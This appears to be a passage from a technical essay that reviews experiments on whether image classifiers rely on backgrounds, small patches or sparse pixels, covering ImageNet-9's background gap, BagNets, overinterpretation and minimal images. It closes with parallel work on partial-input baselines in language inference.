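Janouskova and colleagues also describe a later study in which Taesiri and colleagues separated objects from backgrounds in the same way for a subset of ImageNet. A classifier trained on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained on objects got wrong. The background evidently helps with many pictures in which the object is hard to recognise. Because the 75% was measured on a subset, it isn't comparable with AlexNet's 14.4% on all 1,000 classes.

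### ImageNet-9

Blacking out an object with a rectangle also makes the picture look unnatural, so the missing object may not be the only cause of a change in accuracy. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, designed a set of altered pictures to separate these causes. Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups 370 ImageNet classes into nine: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each of the nine has 5,045 training and 450 test pictures, so guessing at random and always choosing the same class both give 11.1% accuracy.

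Xiao and colleagues made seven variants, two of which use the object's bounding box. Only-BG-B fills the box with black, and Only-BG-T fills it with copies of the largest strip of background outside the box. The researchers avoided programs that generate a plausible filling, because such a program might fill a hole in a flower by adding an insect.

The other five use GrabCut, an algorithm that traces the object's outline. No-FG blacks out the object and keeps its silhouette, while Only-FG blacks out everything else. The three Mixed variants paste the object onto a tiled background from another picture. The new background comes from the same class in Mixed-Same, a random class in Mixed-Rand, and the next class on the list in Mixed-Next. For the test set, Xiao and colleagues removed bad outlines by hand, as well as backgrounds that still contained an example of the class.

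The table gives results for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer convolutional network. The last column is for a copy trained on about four times as many pictures of the same nine classes, all unaltered.

| Test pictures | Trained on the same variant | Trained on unaltered pictures | Trained on the larger unaltered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 86.0% | 96.3% |
| Only-BG-B (black box) | 54.3% | 32.9% | 34.0% |
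| Only-BG-T (tiled box) | 50.3% | 40.5% | 43.6% |
| No-FG (black silhouette) | 70.9% | 42.2% | 55.8% |
| Only-FG (object on black) | 84.2% | 63.2% | 84.1% |
| Mixed-Same | 74.4% | 73.8% | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.5% | 53.6% | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 78.1% | 48.8% | 71.2% |

Networks trained only on backgrounds picked the right class out of nine about half the time. Networks trained on ordinary images did nearly as well on the tiled backgrounds, scoring 40.5% and 43.6%, even though the object had been present during their training.

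Networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes did much worse on the tiled backgrounds, scoring between 11.9% and 20.7%. This may be partly because they can also output any of the 630 classes outside the nine groups, such as a kind of landscape. If those answers count as errors, uniform guessing among the 1,000 classes would score $370/9{,}000$, or 4.1%, instead of 11.1%.

### The background gap

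To measure how much the background matters when the object is present, Xiao and colleagues use the background gap,

$$\text{gap}=\text{accuracy on Mixed-Same}-\text{accuracy on Mixed-Rand}.$$

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the original surroundings in both Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, so subtracting one accuracy from the other largely removes the effect of these flaws. For the ResNet-50 trained on the larger set, accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points between the original pictures and Mixed-Same, where the background is still of the right kind. It fell by a further 14.3 points on Mixed-Rand, and only this second fall is the background gap. On Mixed-Next, where the background is always from the wrong class, accuracy was 18.7 points lower than on Mixed-Same.

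Across the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the larger set, the gap in accuracy between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 12.6 to 22.0 points. For networks trained on all of ImageNet, it ranged from 6.0 to 13.6. The researchers tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or greater number of pictures explained the difference, and neither accounted for much of it. The two copies of ResNet-50 did about equally well on random backgrounds, with 76.3% for the one trained on ImageNet and 75.6% for the other. The ImageNet copy had a smaller gap because it did worse on same-class backgrounds, at 82.3% compared with 89.9%.

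The gap can also arise without training on complete backgrounds. The network trained on Only-FG, where everything around the object is black, scored 47.6% on Mixed-Same and 35.9% on Mixed-Rand, a gap of nearly 12 points. Its training objects may have kept a fringe of their surroundings, because nobody corrected the training outlines by hand, or a patch of leaves may resemble the texture of some insects. Training on Mixed-Rand, where the background doesn't predict the class, removed the gap, but accuracy on the original pictures was 73.2%, compared with 86.0% after ordinary training.

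Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the network trained on unaltered ImageNet-9 pictures needs the background to classify about 35% of them. They count every picture that the network gets right in its original form but wrong in its Mixed-Rand version. The estimate is too high because the pasting itself causes some of these errors. The network's accuracy fell by 12 points even on Mixed-Same, where the background still suggested the right class.

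### Choosing the worst background

For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead of the object's. (Their ICLR abstract rounds this to 88%.) The error rate with a random background was much lower, at about 24% for the ResNet-50 trained on the larger set.

The search makes the number high. If it covered every test background from the other eight classes, each object had $8\times450=3{,}600$ chances to meet a background that changed the answer. Suppose each had the same small probability $p$ of doing so, independently of the others. The probability that at least one succeeds is

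$$1-(1-p)^{3600},$$

which reaches 87.5% when $p$ is only about 0.06%. Real backgrounds differ greatly in their effect. The most effective background from an insect picture made the network answer "insect" for 52% of the objects that were not insects, while most had much less effect. Taken together, the insect backgrounds succeeded with 66.6% of those objects.

A background chosen for one picture and one network may be hard only for that combination. In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) looked for a more general effect, using photographs from Common Objects in Context, a collection with an outline for every object. Li pasted eight kinds of object onto eight kinds of background and used 20 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest one-to-one pairing. On new photographs, other classifiers averaged 50.3% accuracy with random pairings and 43.7% with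 the hardest one.

Li included only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when he pasted objects back onto their own backgrounds, so the pasting itself probably did not cause the 6.6-point fall. Most of the fall came from two pairs, aeroplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea. Some mismatched backgrounds are therefore hard for classifiers in general, but the average effect of mismatched backgrounds is far smaller than readers might expect from the 87.5% figure.

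### Do better networks depend less on backgrounds?

Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate networks tend to do better on backgrounds alone but have a smaller background gap. The table shows the least and most accurate networks in each group.

| Network | Original | Background alone (tiled) | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine classes, least accurate | 86.7% | 41.5% | 76.2% | 54.2% | 22.0 |
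| Nine classes, most accurate | 97.6% | 45.7% | 91.0% | 78.0% | 13.0 |
| All ImageNet, least accurate | 91.0% | 15.7% | 69.7% | 56.1% | 13.6 |
| All ImageNet, most accurate | 96.8% | 20.6% | 85.4% | 77.6% | 7.8 |

The two findings are compatible. Suppose a network compares the right class with its closest alternative by adding the evidence from the object and the background. In a weak network, the object contributes 1 and a misleading background −1.5, so the total is negative and the answer is wrong. In a better network, the object contributes 4 and the background −2, so the total is positive and the answer is right. The better network gets more information from the background, but its gain from the object is larger, so the misleading background no longer changes the answer.

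Better networks depend less on backgrounds by some measures but not by others. The accuracy gap between same-class and random backgrounds, in percentage points, has to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, but the ratio of the error rates does not. Among the networks trained on nine classes, switching from same-class to random backgrounds raised the error rate of the least accurate network from 23.8% to 45.8%, or 1.9 times, and that of the most accurate from 9.0% to 22.0%, or 2.4 times. Better networks make fewer mistakes on unhelpful backgrounds, which matters in practice, but the background accounts for at least as large a share of the mistakes that remain.

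*Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020), a second study from that year, found the same pattern in a larger group of networks. It tested 32 networks on 31,801 ImageNet validation pictures with the object replaced by a white patch. Top-1 accuracy rose from 0.89% for ResNet-18, a small network, to 5.88% for a large one whose training data included a vast collection of web images. On the unaltered pictures, these two networks scored 74.3% and 87.4%. ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-18, scored 1.55% with the object removed, so more training data probably doesn't explain the whole rise.

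Sehwag and colleagues also kept the object and replaced the background with plain white or a texture. Accuracy fell for every network, but less for the stronger ones. They had no control like Mixed-Same, so these drops include the effect of making the picture look artificial.

AlexNet is older and weaker than any of these models, yet it scored 3.8% on Zhu and colleagues' blacked-out pictures, more than four times ResNet-18's score. The choice of pictures probably explains much of the difference. Sehwag and colleagues left out pictures in which the object filled less than 5% of the frame, because most networks still classified them correctly after masking. They also left out those in which it filled more than 70%. The colour of the patch differed too, so the two studies' scores aren't directly comparable.

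### What the mask gives away

Blacking out an object removes its pixels but leaves a hole with the object's size, position and proportions. A long, low rectangle is more likely to have held a train than a lighthouse. A mask that follows the object's outline also reveals its shape. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a hole shaped like sunglasses may suggest "sunglasses", and that even a plain rectangle might resemble a class such as "crate".

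The problem is worse if the network also trains on masked pictures, because it can learn to associate the holes with particular classes. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) calls this class information leakage and describes a case in which a retrained classifier could reach high accuracy from the location of the hidden pixels alone. Zhu and colleagues trained their background network on masked pictures without controlling for the rectangles, so its 14.4% accuracy is not a pure measure of how well backgrounds predict the class.

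On ImageNet-9, networks trained and tested on images with the object replaced by its silhouette scored 70.9%, compared with 54.3% for black rectangles and 50.3% for tiled ones. Most of the roughly 17-point gap between silhouettes and black rectangles probably comes from the object's shape, but a silhouette also leaves more of the background visible than a rectangle does.

When the objects were put back, the accuracy of the network trained on rectangles fell from 54.3% to 42.1%, while that of the network trained on tiles fell only from 50.3% to 49.1%. This is consistent with the first network having learned to use the rectangles. Tiling hides the hole better, though seams can still reveal its size.

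Xiao and colleagues estimated the remaining leakage by testing networks trained on images whose backgrounds did not indicate the class. On tiled backgrounds, a network trained on objects against black scored 22.6%, and one trained on Mixed-Rand scored 14.6%. Chance was 11.1%, so they scored 11.5 and 3.5 points above chance without having learned a link between background and class. The network trained on tiled backgrounds scored 39.1 points above chance. By this estimate, object size and similar traces would account for about a tenth to three tenths of that gain.

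This is only a rough estimate. The objects cut out for training may have included some background, which would make the estimate too high. But neither network had trained on pictures with holes, so neither could have learned what the holes mean, which would make it too low. A more direct test would be to train a classifier on only the four coordinates of each bounding box.

The background gap mostly avoids this problem because it compares Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand, which contain the same objects at the same sizes. However, any trace of the object removed from the new background remains, and in Mixed-Same that object belongs to the correct class.

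### Newer networks

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet validation pictures and used an inpainting program to fill the holes with plausible scenery instead of rectangles. People supervised the results. They tested 35 networks trained in the ordinary way, including vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and repeatedly exchange information among them. On backgrounds alone, six representative networks averaged 13.3% top-1 accuracy. The best top-5 accuracy among all 35 was about 40%.

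The 13.3% accuracy amounts to about 151 of the 1,137 pictures, whereas uniform guessing would get about one right. About a quarter of the wrong answers were among the 25 classes most similar to the right one, compared with about 3% for random answers. The inpainted pictures contain no black rectangle, so the shape of a visible mask can't explain these results. But the inpainting program may have painted in something related to the missing object, as Xiao and colleagues feared.

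The networks were 12 to 16 points less accurate when objects appeared alone on a black, white or random-noise background than on the original pictures. Bersch and colleagues then pasted objects onto backgrounds from increasingly dissimilar classes. Accuracy fell in all 35 networks, by 9 to 19 points from the most to the least similar backgrounds.

Newer networks still have a background gap on ImageNet-9. *LeVLJEPA* (2026) tests a vision transformer trained on pictures and their captions. A simple classifier using its output scored 97.0% on the original pictures, 91.0% on Mixed-Same and 79.8% on Mixed-Rand. Its background gap of 11.3 points is only slightly smaller than the 13.0 points of the most accurate nine-class network in 2020.

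More advanced training does not reliably reduce the gap. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) reports that transformers such as DINOv2, which first learn from unlabelled images, have a larger gap than standard networks trained only on ImageNet. A model designed to mask out parts of the image had the smallest gap in that comparison, at 2.4 points. Some networks trained to reduce bias had a slightly smaller gap than ordinary ones but were much less accurate on the individual variants, so the gap is hard to interpret without those accuracies.

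In a transformer, evidence for the class at a background patch may have come from the object. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) examined the class scores at each position in several networks. Two transformers gave the correct class somewhere in the background of about 90% of unaltered pictures. That share dropped steeply when the researchers covered the object, so much of the evidence had spread from the object to the background patches inside the network. The background experiments avoid this problem by removing the object from the picture itself.

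### Whole backgrounds and 20-pixel crops

AlexNet's 14.4% accuracy on backgrounds is 144 times chance for 1,000 classes, while the 0.69% from the 20-pixel crops in 2015 was less than five times chance for 689 classes. The 50.3% on ImageNet-9 is also about 4.5 times chance, but with nine classes even a perfect score would be only nine times chance.

Imagenette has ten classes, which makes it a closer comparison for ImageNet-9. A network trained on Imagenette's corner crops scored 17%, or 7 points above chance, while the network trained on ImageNet-9's tiled backgrounds scored 39 points above chance. The ImageNet-9 network had about five times as many training pictures per class and may have been helped by traces of the removed objects, but most of the difference probably comes from how much of the scene was visible. A whole background can show a reef, a road or a rider, but a 20-pixel corner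 almost never does.

Scores on whole backgrounds, like the crop results, don't distinguish the effect of context from that of acquisition artefacts. The background gap doesn't either, because the objects pasted into Mixed-Rand images keep traces of their original photographs. A network that identified the class from camera noise within the object's outline could have a gap of zero.

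## How small a piece of an image is enough for recognition?

Unlike background tests, which remove the object and keep the scene, other experiments keep some of the object's pixels but never show the object whole. The classifier sees either small patches, each processed separately, or a sparse set of pixels. If it does well, it may be using fur or feathers, which belong to the object, so its success doesn't necessarily indicate dataset bias. These experiments also help test the premise behind the fragment test, that a person couldn't identify the object from such a small crop.

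### BagNets

In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) built a network that can process only a small patch of an image at a time. They named it BagNet after bag-of-words, an old method of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order. Before deep networks, the best image classifiers used small image features in much the same way and reached up to 75% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet.

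BagNet is a version of ResNet-50 in which most of the filters are one pixel wide instead of three. A filter three pixels wide mixes each point with its neighbours, so many layers of them combine information from the whole picture. Filters one pixel wide don't mix neighbouring points, so by limiting the number of wider filters, Brendel and Bethge restricted the network to patches of 9 by 9, 17 by 17 or 33 by 33 pixels in a picture of 224 by 224.

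For each patch $x_i$, the network computes a list of 2,048 numbers, $h(x_i)$. It multiplies them by the weights $w_c$ for each class $c$ and adds a constant $b_c$, which gives the patch's evidence for that class. It then averages the evidence over all $N$ patches and converts the averages into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$\ell_c=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(w_c\cdot h(x_i)+b_c\right),\qquad P(c)=\frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_k e^{\ell_k}}.$$

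Suppose a photograph of a tench, a large freshwater fish, had only three patches, and the network knew only three classes. The evidence might look like this:

| Patch | Tench | Boat | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingers holding the fish | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Scales | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Green water | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after softmax | 79% | 11% | 11% |

The network classifies the image as "tench", and reordering the patches would not change the class or its probability. If somebody painted over the fingers so that their patch gave no evidence for any class, the averages would be 1, 1 and 0, and tench and boat would tie at 42%.

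The table shows the accuracy of the three real BagNets on ImageNet, where random guessing has a top-5 accuracy of 0.5%. The figure for the smallest patches comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021).

| Patch size (pixels) | Share of the picture | Patches that fit without overlapping | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 0.16% | 576 | 70.0% |
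| 17×17 | 0.58% | 169 | 80.5% |
| 33×33 | 2.2% | 36 | 87.6% |

With 17-pixel patches, BagNet matches the accuracy of AlexNet, which uses the whole picture. The 2021 paper also describes a much simpler classifier, which compares pieces of each picture with 2,048 patches picked at random from the dataset. It reached 54.3% top-5 accuracy with 6-by-6-pixel patches, but the pictures were shrunk to 64 pixels a side, so each patch covered more of the scene than a patch with the same number of pixels would for BagNet.

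These scores look hard to reconcile with the 0.69% that Model and Shamir's classifier achieved on single ImageNet crops of 20 by 20 pixels, because the patches and crops are about the same size. Brendel and Bethge shrank each picture until its shorter side was 256 pixels, so a 17-pixel patch from a 500 by 375 photograph covers an area about 25 pixels across in the original.

BagNet is a far stronger classifier, trained on over a million pictures, and top-5 accuracy is an easier measure than top-1. But the biggest difference is probably that BagNet combines evidence from the whole picture. Suppose the evidence in one patch favours the right class over a rival by a fifth of the standard deviation of its noise. Choosing between the two classes from that patch alone would give the right answer only 58% of the time. If 169 patches had independent noise, averaging them would reduce the noise by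 a factor of 13 and give the right answer more than 99% of the time. Neighbouring patches resemble each other, so the real benefit is smaller, but BagNet's 80.5% still clearly overstates the accuracy of a single 17-pixel patch.

### Which patches carry the evidence?

A BagNet computes evidence for each patch separately, so Brendel and Bethge could map where in a picture the evidence came from. In ten randomly chosen test pictures, most of it came from around the object's shape or from distinctive parts, such as an animal's eyes or legs. Little came from backgrounds, such as the forest behind a deer.

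For several classes, many of the patches with the strongest evidence anywhere in the validation set showed a characteristic part of the object. Beaks were strong evidence for flamingos, which made other birds such as storks easy to mistake for them. Lettering was strong evidence for book jackets, and the networks also responded to it on T-shirts and websites. BagNet classified one picture of a cleaver as "Granny Smith" because the curved green edge of a piece of cucumber looked enough like an apple.

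For the tench, by contrast, the patches with the most evidence for the class often showed fingers in front of a greenish background, because many of the pictures show somebody holding up the fish as a trophy. A network that relies on fingers has learned how anglers pose with the fish, and that cue would be missing from a photograph of a tench under water.

Ten heat maps and a selection of the strongest patches don't show how much of BagNet's accuracy comes from objects and how much from their surroundings. This would be easy to estimate, because the total evidence is a plain average over patches and can be split into the contributions from patches inside and outside the annotators' bounding boxes. Brendel and Bethge don't report this split.

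### Do ordinary networks recognise objects in the same way?

BagNets reach high accuracy on ImageNet from small patches alone, but an ordinary network could still use the arrangement of the parts. Brendel and Bethge tested this with a program that generates a new picture with the same local textures as the original but a different arrangement. VGG16 scored 90.1% on the originals and 79.4% on the rearranged pictures, many of which people found much harder to recognise. However, the program matches textures using a network's internal responses, and it works well for VGG but not for ResNet or DenseNet. The small fall in accuracy may therefore be more a property of VGG than of networks in general.

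In another experiment, the researchers covered the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that BagNet-17 weighted most heavily, about 13% of each picture. The average probability of the leading class fell to 0.15 for VGG16 but only to 0.37 for ResNet-152, a much deeper network. Covering these squares reduced the probabilities more than covering squares chosen by any of four standard methods that analyse the tested network itself. BagNets and ordinary networks thus use many of the same parts of an image, but deeper networks are less affected when those parts are missing.

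*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which a ResNet-50 and a BagNet use different cues. Both were trained to decide whether a drawing contained a closed or an open outline among stray lines. The ResNet-50 was right 99.95% of the time. The BagNet, which was limited to patches 33 pixels across, was right nearly 90% of the time, although it could never follow an outline all the way round. It had apparently learned to treat a short line with a loose end as a sign of an open outline, which worked because all the stray lines in the training pictures were longer.

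When Funke and colleagues added shorter stray lines, BagNet failed but ResNet still did well. ResNet evidently didn't depend heavily on the loose ends, even though using them alone would have been enough for a fairly high score.

### Removing most of the pixels

A BagNet uses complete patches from all over the picture. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, instead searched for the few pixels an ordinary network needs to keep its confidence in the same answer high. They say a network overinterprets a picture if it finds strong evidence for a class in a part that means nothing to a person.

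They began with CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. The search hides each remaining pixel in turn, measures how much the network's confidence drops, and permanently removes the pixel whose absence lowers confidence least. It repeats this until no pixels are left, so the pixels most important to the network's answer are removed last. It then restores pixels in reverse order until the network is confident enough, with all the other pixels set to the dataset's average value.

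A picture of 299 by 299 pixels, the size used for ImageNet, would need about four billion runs of the network. Carter and colleagues therefore used the gradient, which estimates from a single calculation how covering each pixel would change the network's confidence. They removed the 100 pixels with the lowest estimated importance, recalculated the gradient and repeated the process. They tested every final selection on the network itself, so the selected pixels are sufficient, although a smaller selection might exist.

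Carter and colleagues found that three networks needed an average of only 2.2% to 2.5% of a CIFAR-10 picture to reach 99% confidence. When they kept 5% of every picture, about 51 pixels, the networks were nearly as accurate as on whole pictures and slightly more confident. On ImageNet, the network Inception v3 needed an average of 9.14% of a picture to reach 90% confidence, with class averages ranging from 1.1% for a bearskin hat to 40.0% for an English foxhound.

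Many of the selected pixels lay outside the object. For a pizza, they were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. Across 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the pixels clustered near the borders. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

The search method may partly explain that pattern. On CIFAR-10, the gradient method also favoured the edges, but the original method, with ties broken at random, selected pixels nearer the centre for one of the same network designs. Both selections were sufficient, so the location of the selected pixels depends on the search method as well as the network.

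### Are the selected pixels valid evidence?

A network's confidence on a few scattered pixels could be a quirk of that network. To check whether the pixels carry information that holds across the dataset, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on selected pixels alone and tested them on selected pixels from new pictures. As a control, they did the same with pixels chosen at random. The table gives top-1 accuracy when networks saw 5% of each CIFAR-10 image or 10% of each ImageNet image.

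| Dataset and network | Whole pictures | Selected pixels, no retraining | Trained and tested on selected pixels | Trained and tested on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet, Inception v3 | 77.2% | 73.9% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 45.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

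Carter and colleagues conclude that the selected pixels are valid statistical patterns in the benchmarks. The new networks did generalise to new pictures. But the search keeps the pixels that best support the class the first network has already chosen, so their arrangement may have revealed that class to the new networks, as the shape of a mask can.

One of their own results strongly suggests that this happened. ResNet20 scored 92.5% on CIFAR-10 when trained and tested on whole pictures, but 94.9% when trained and tested on the 5% of pixels that the stronger ResNet18 had selected. Removing 95% of a picture can't add information about what it shows, but the choice of pixels can add information about ResNet18's answer. Every network trained on ResNet18's selections also had an accuracy close to ResNet18's own.

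To guard against this kind of leak, Carter and colleagues ran the search for the class the network predicted, not the true label, so the selection wouldn't reveal the right answer when the network was wrong. But ResNet18's prediction is right about 95% of the time, so revealing it is nearly as helpful as revealing the label.

The selected pixels were also much less useful to other networks trained on whole images. One ResNet18 classified 94.8% of its own selections correctly, but a second, identical except for its random starting weights, classified only 25.8% of them correctly. Carter and colleagues think that different networks rely on different patterns. This is plausible, but it would make the selected pixels weaker evidence of a specific flaw in CIFAR-10.

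Random pixels avoid the leak because their positions don't depend on the image. They still gave an accuracy of about five times chance on CIFAR-10 and 64.5% on ImageNet with Inception v3. Inception v3's top-5 accuracy was slightly higher with random pixels (85.4%) than with selected ones (83.7%).

However, random pixels are spread over both the object and the background. In a 299 by 299 picture, 10% of the pixels is about 8,940, roughly as many as in a complete picture 95 pixels wide and high. A network trained on such pictures could learn to recognise a dog from the pixels that fall on it. The result therefore shows that ImageNet pictures contain many more pixels than a network needs, but not that the signal lies outside the object.

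Carter and colleagues also tested four people on 100 CIFAR-10 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. The people saw no training examples.

| Pixels shown | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |
| 100% (separate study) | About 94% |

People did far worse than the networks on the 5% selections, but Carter and colleagues had chosen both the pictures and the pixels by how well networks handled them, which favoured the networks. People still scored nearly twice the 10% expected from guessing, even though the pictures look meaningless. The researchers suggest that colour helped, since blue sky makes an aeroplane, ship or bird more likely. They did not run a similar test on ImageNet.

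### The smallest images that people recognise

In *Atoms of recognition in human and computer vision*, Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) searched for the smallest pieces of a picture that people can recognise. They started with a recognisable picture of an object and repeatedly cropped it or lowered its resolution. They stopped when fewer than half the viewers could name the object in any slightly reduced version.

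These minimal images were only about 15 samples across, where a sample is one point of the picture at the reduced resolution. Funke and colleagues report that a slight further reduction lowered the share of people who recognised the object by 71 percentage points on average.

A minimal image, with about 225 samples, is hardly comparable to a 20 by 20 crop, with 400 pixels. Ullman and colleagues searched for the most recognisable parts of objects, whereas the fragment test uses crops from a fixed or random place that may contain no part of the object. Minimal images could also have a lower resolution, so 15 samples might span a whole eye or head, while a 20-pixel crop of a full-size photograph might show only a patch of cheek.

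The number of pixels therefore matters less than which part of the scene they cover. People recognise about 94% of CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide but usually show the whole object. So when people fail to recognise a 20-pixel crop, the cause is more likely its location and narrow view than its low pixel count.

Ullman and colleagues also tested computer programs on the human minimal images. The programs' recognition fell by only 0.14 on average after the slight reduction, and the researchers concluded that people use features and processes that the programs lacked. Funke and colleagues object that the images had been chosen based on people's responses, so they repeated the search on the same original pictures with BagNet-33 in place of the viewers. The probability BagNet-33 gave to the right class fell by 0.99 from its own minimal images to the best of the slightly reduced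 versions.

This is good evidence that a network can also stop recognising an object abruptly, but BagNet-33's 0.99 isn't directly comparable with the human 0.71. The human figure is based on the share of many viewers who recognise the object. That share would fall gradually if each viewer stopped recognising the object suddenly but at a slightly different size. BagNet-33 is a single network, so its result isn't averaged in this way, and its higher figure doesn't mean that it is more sensitive than a person.

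Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, found sudden changes in recognition in ordinary networks too. They took 500 ImageNet pictures and gave three networks every square crop of certain sizes, enlarged to fit the network's input. They looked for crops where shifting the square by one pixel, or shrinking it by two, changed the top-5 result from right to wrong or the reverse.

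When square crops were one fifth as wide as the picture's shorter side, at least one way of shrinking the crop changed ResNet's result in nearly 8% of cases. Every way of shrinking it changed the result in about 0.4% of cases. Even when the crops were four fifths as wide as the shorter side, at least one way of shrinking them changed the result in nearly 2% of cases. People could hardly see the difference between the original and shrunken crops and recognised them at similar rates.

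Most of the unstable crops were inside the object, but some contained only background, which fits Zhu and colleagues' finding that networks can classify pictures from backgrounds alone. Because moving a crop by one pixel can change the answer, the fragment test needs many crops to give reliable evidence of what a network has learned.

Networks also have no single minimum crop size for recognition. *On the Minimal Recognizable Image Patch* (2020) describes a network that finds the most informative square in a picture and classifies the picture from that square alone. The smallest square that was enough varied between classes and between pictures of the same class, and it grew with the accuracy required.

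### Could people really not recognise the fragments?

Model and Shamir judged only by eye that their crops were unrecognisable, and the later studies that use the same square don't compare their programs with people either. An experiment is hardly necessary for the blank corners of NEC Animals, since it is very unlikely that anyone could tell 60 toys apart by blank squares that look the same.

The claim that people can't recognise the crops is more doubtful for ImageNet, because the classifier barely recognised those crops itself. A person who matched the classifier would name about seven objects correctly in 1,000 crops, compared with one or two by guessing, and would probably feel that the crops were unrecognisable. Looking at a few crops can't rule out that people have such a small ability.

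A proper comparison would show people labelled crops from every class, as the classifier had seen, then ask them to assign new crops to the same classes. People would struggle to remember examples from 689 classes, so ten or twenty would be more practical. If people also scored above chance, the signal would be at least partly visible to them. If only the classifier did, the signal would more likely be something people don't notice, such as compression or sensor noise.

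Even that result wouldn't prove dataset bias, because a crop that nobody can name may still hold information about the object, as patches of glaze do in COIL. BagNets reach high accuracy with patches no larger than these crops, and much of their evidence seems to come from beaks, eyes, lettering and other parts of objects. A classifier that uses fur texture is also recognising something about the animal, if only weakly.

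Brendel and Bethge point out that a network that relies on textures such as fur will fail on cartoons, which lack them. It might also mistake a cushion printed with zebra stripes for a zebra. But relying on stripes differs from relying on fingers to recognise a tench or on bamboo to recognise a panda, because a real zebra keeps its stripes when the background and photographer change.

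## Does success on fragments show that a model ignores the object?

If a classifier succeeds on fragments that exclude the object, the dataset contains cues outside the object. This alone does not show that a particular model trained on whole pictures relies on those cues or ignores the object.

Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of boats and cars, and the object always reveals the class. 80% of the pictures show a boat on water or a car on a road, and the other 20% show a boat on a road or a car on water. A classifier trained only on background crops will learn to predict "boat" from water and "car" from road, and will score 80%. That score is a property of the pictures, so it stays the same whichever other model is being evaluated.

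The table shows four models that classify whole pictures. The last column is for pictures in which each object has been pasted onto a random background, which matches the object's class half the time.

| How the model decides | Benchmark | Random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| From the object, always correctly | 100% | 100% |
| From the background alone | 80% | 50% |
| From the object when it is clear (60% of pictures), otherwise by guessing | 80% | 80% |
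| From the object when it is clear, otherwise from the background | 92% | 80% |

A benchmark score of 80% could come from a model that never uses the object, or from one that uses only the object but recognises it only some of the time. Testing on random backgrounds distinguishes these models, but the fragment test doesn't, because it gives 80% for both. The model in the last row relies on the background only when the object is unclear, and scores 12 points higher on the benchmark than it would if it guessed instead.

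Real networks also fall between the extremes: on ImageNet-9, random backgrounds lowered their accuracy, but they still recognised most of the objects.

### The same problem in language research

Language researchers have studied this distinction more closely. In natural language inference, a program takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The answer should depend on both sentences. To build SNLI, a collection of 570,000 such pairs, researchers showed workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three answers.

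*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) notes that the workers often used words such as "no" and "sleeping" in contradictions. A classifier given only the hypothesis, known as a partial-input baseline, can therefore do much better than chance. The crop-trained fragment test applies the same method to pictures.

In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a model that reads both sentences takes the same shortcut. The language model RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI when trained on both sentences and 70% when trained on hypotheses alone. They then took 300 examples that seemed solvable from simple cues and rewrote each premise to change the right answer, leaving the hypothesis the same. For example, the claim that a girl is riding her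 ox in a desert contradicts a premise set in a green field but follows from one set in the Sahara.

A model that ignored the premise would repeat its old answer. RoBERTa gave the new correct answer for an average of 73% of the edited examples. A simple classifier based on word counts, also given both sentences, was correct on only 16%, so the edits had not introduced an obvious new clue to the answer.

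Srikanth and Rudinger call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs", which show that a model might be ignoring the rest of the input but can't prove that it is. The title of their paper overstates their results, since RoBERTa's accuracy was only 42% when the answer changed from neutral to entailment, and some of its errors may well come from the cues in the hypothesis.

Elazar and colleagues automated the test and extended it to ten datasets. They replaced the premise with one from another example chosen at random, which should make the answer neutral, and counted how often a model dropped its original answer of entailment or contradiction. On MNLI, another inference dataset, models did so in only 47% to 82% of cases and otherwise kept their answer despite the unrelated premise.

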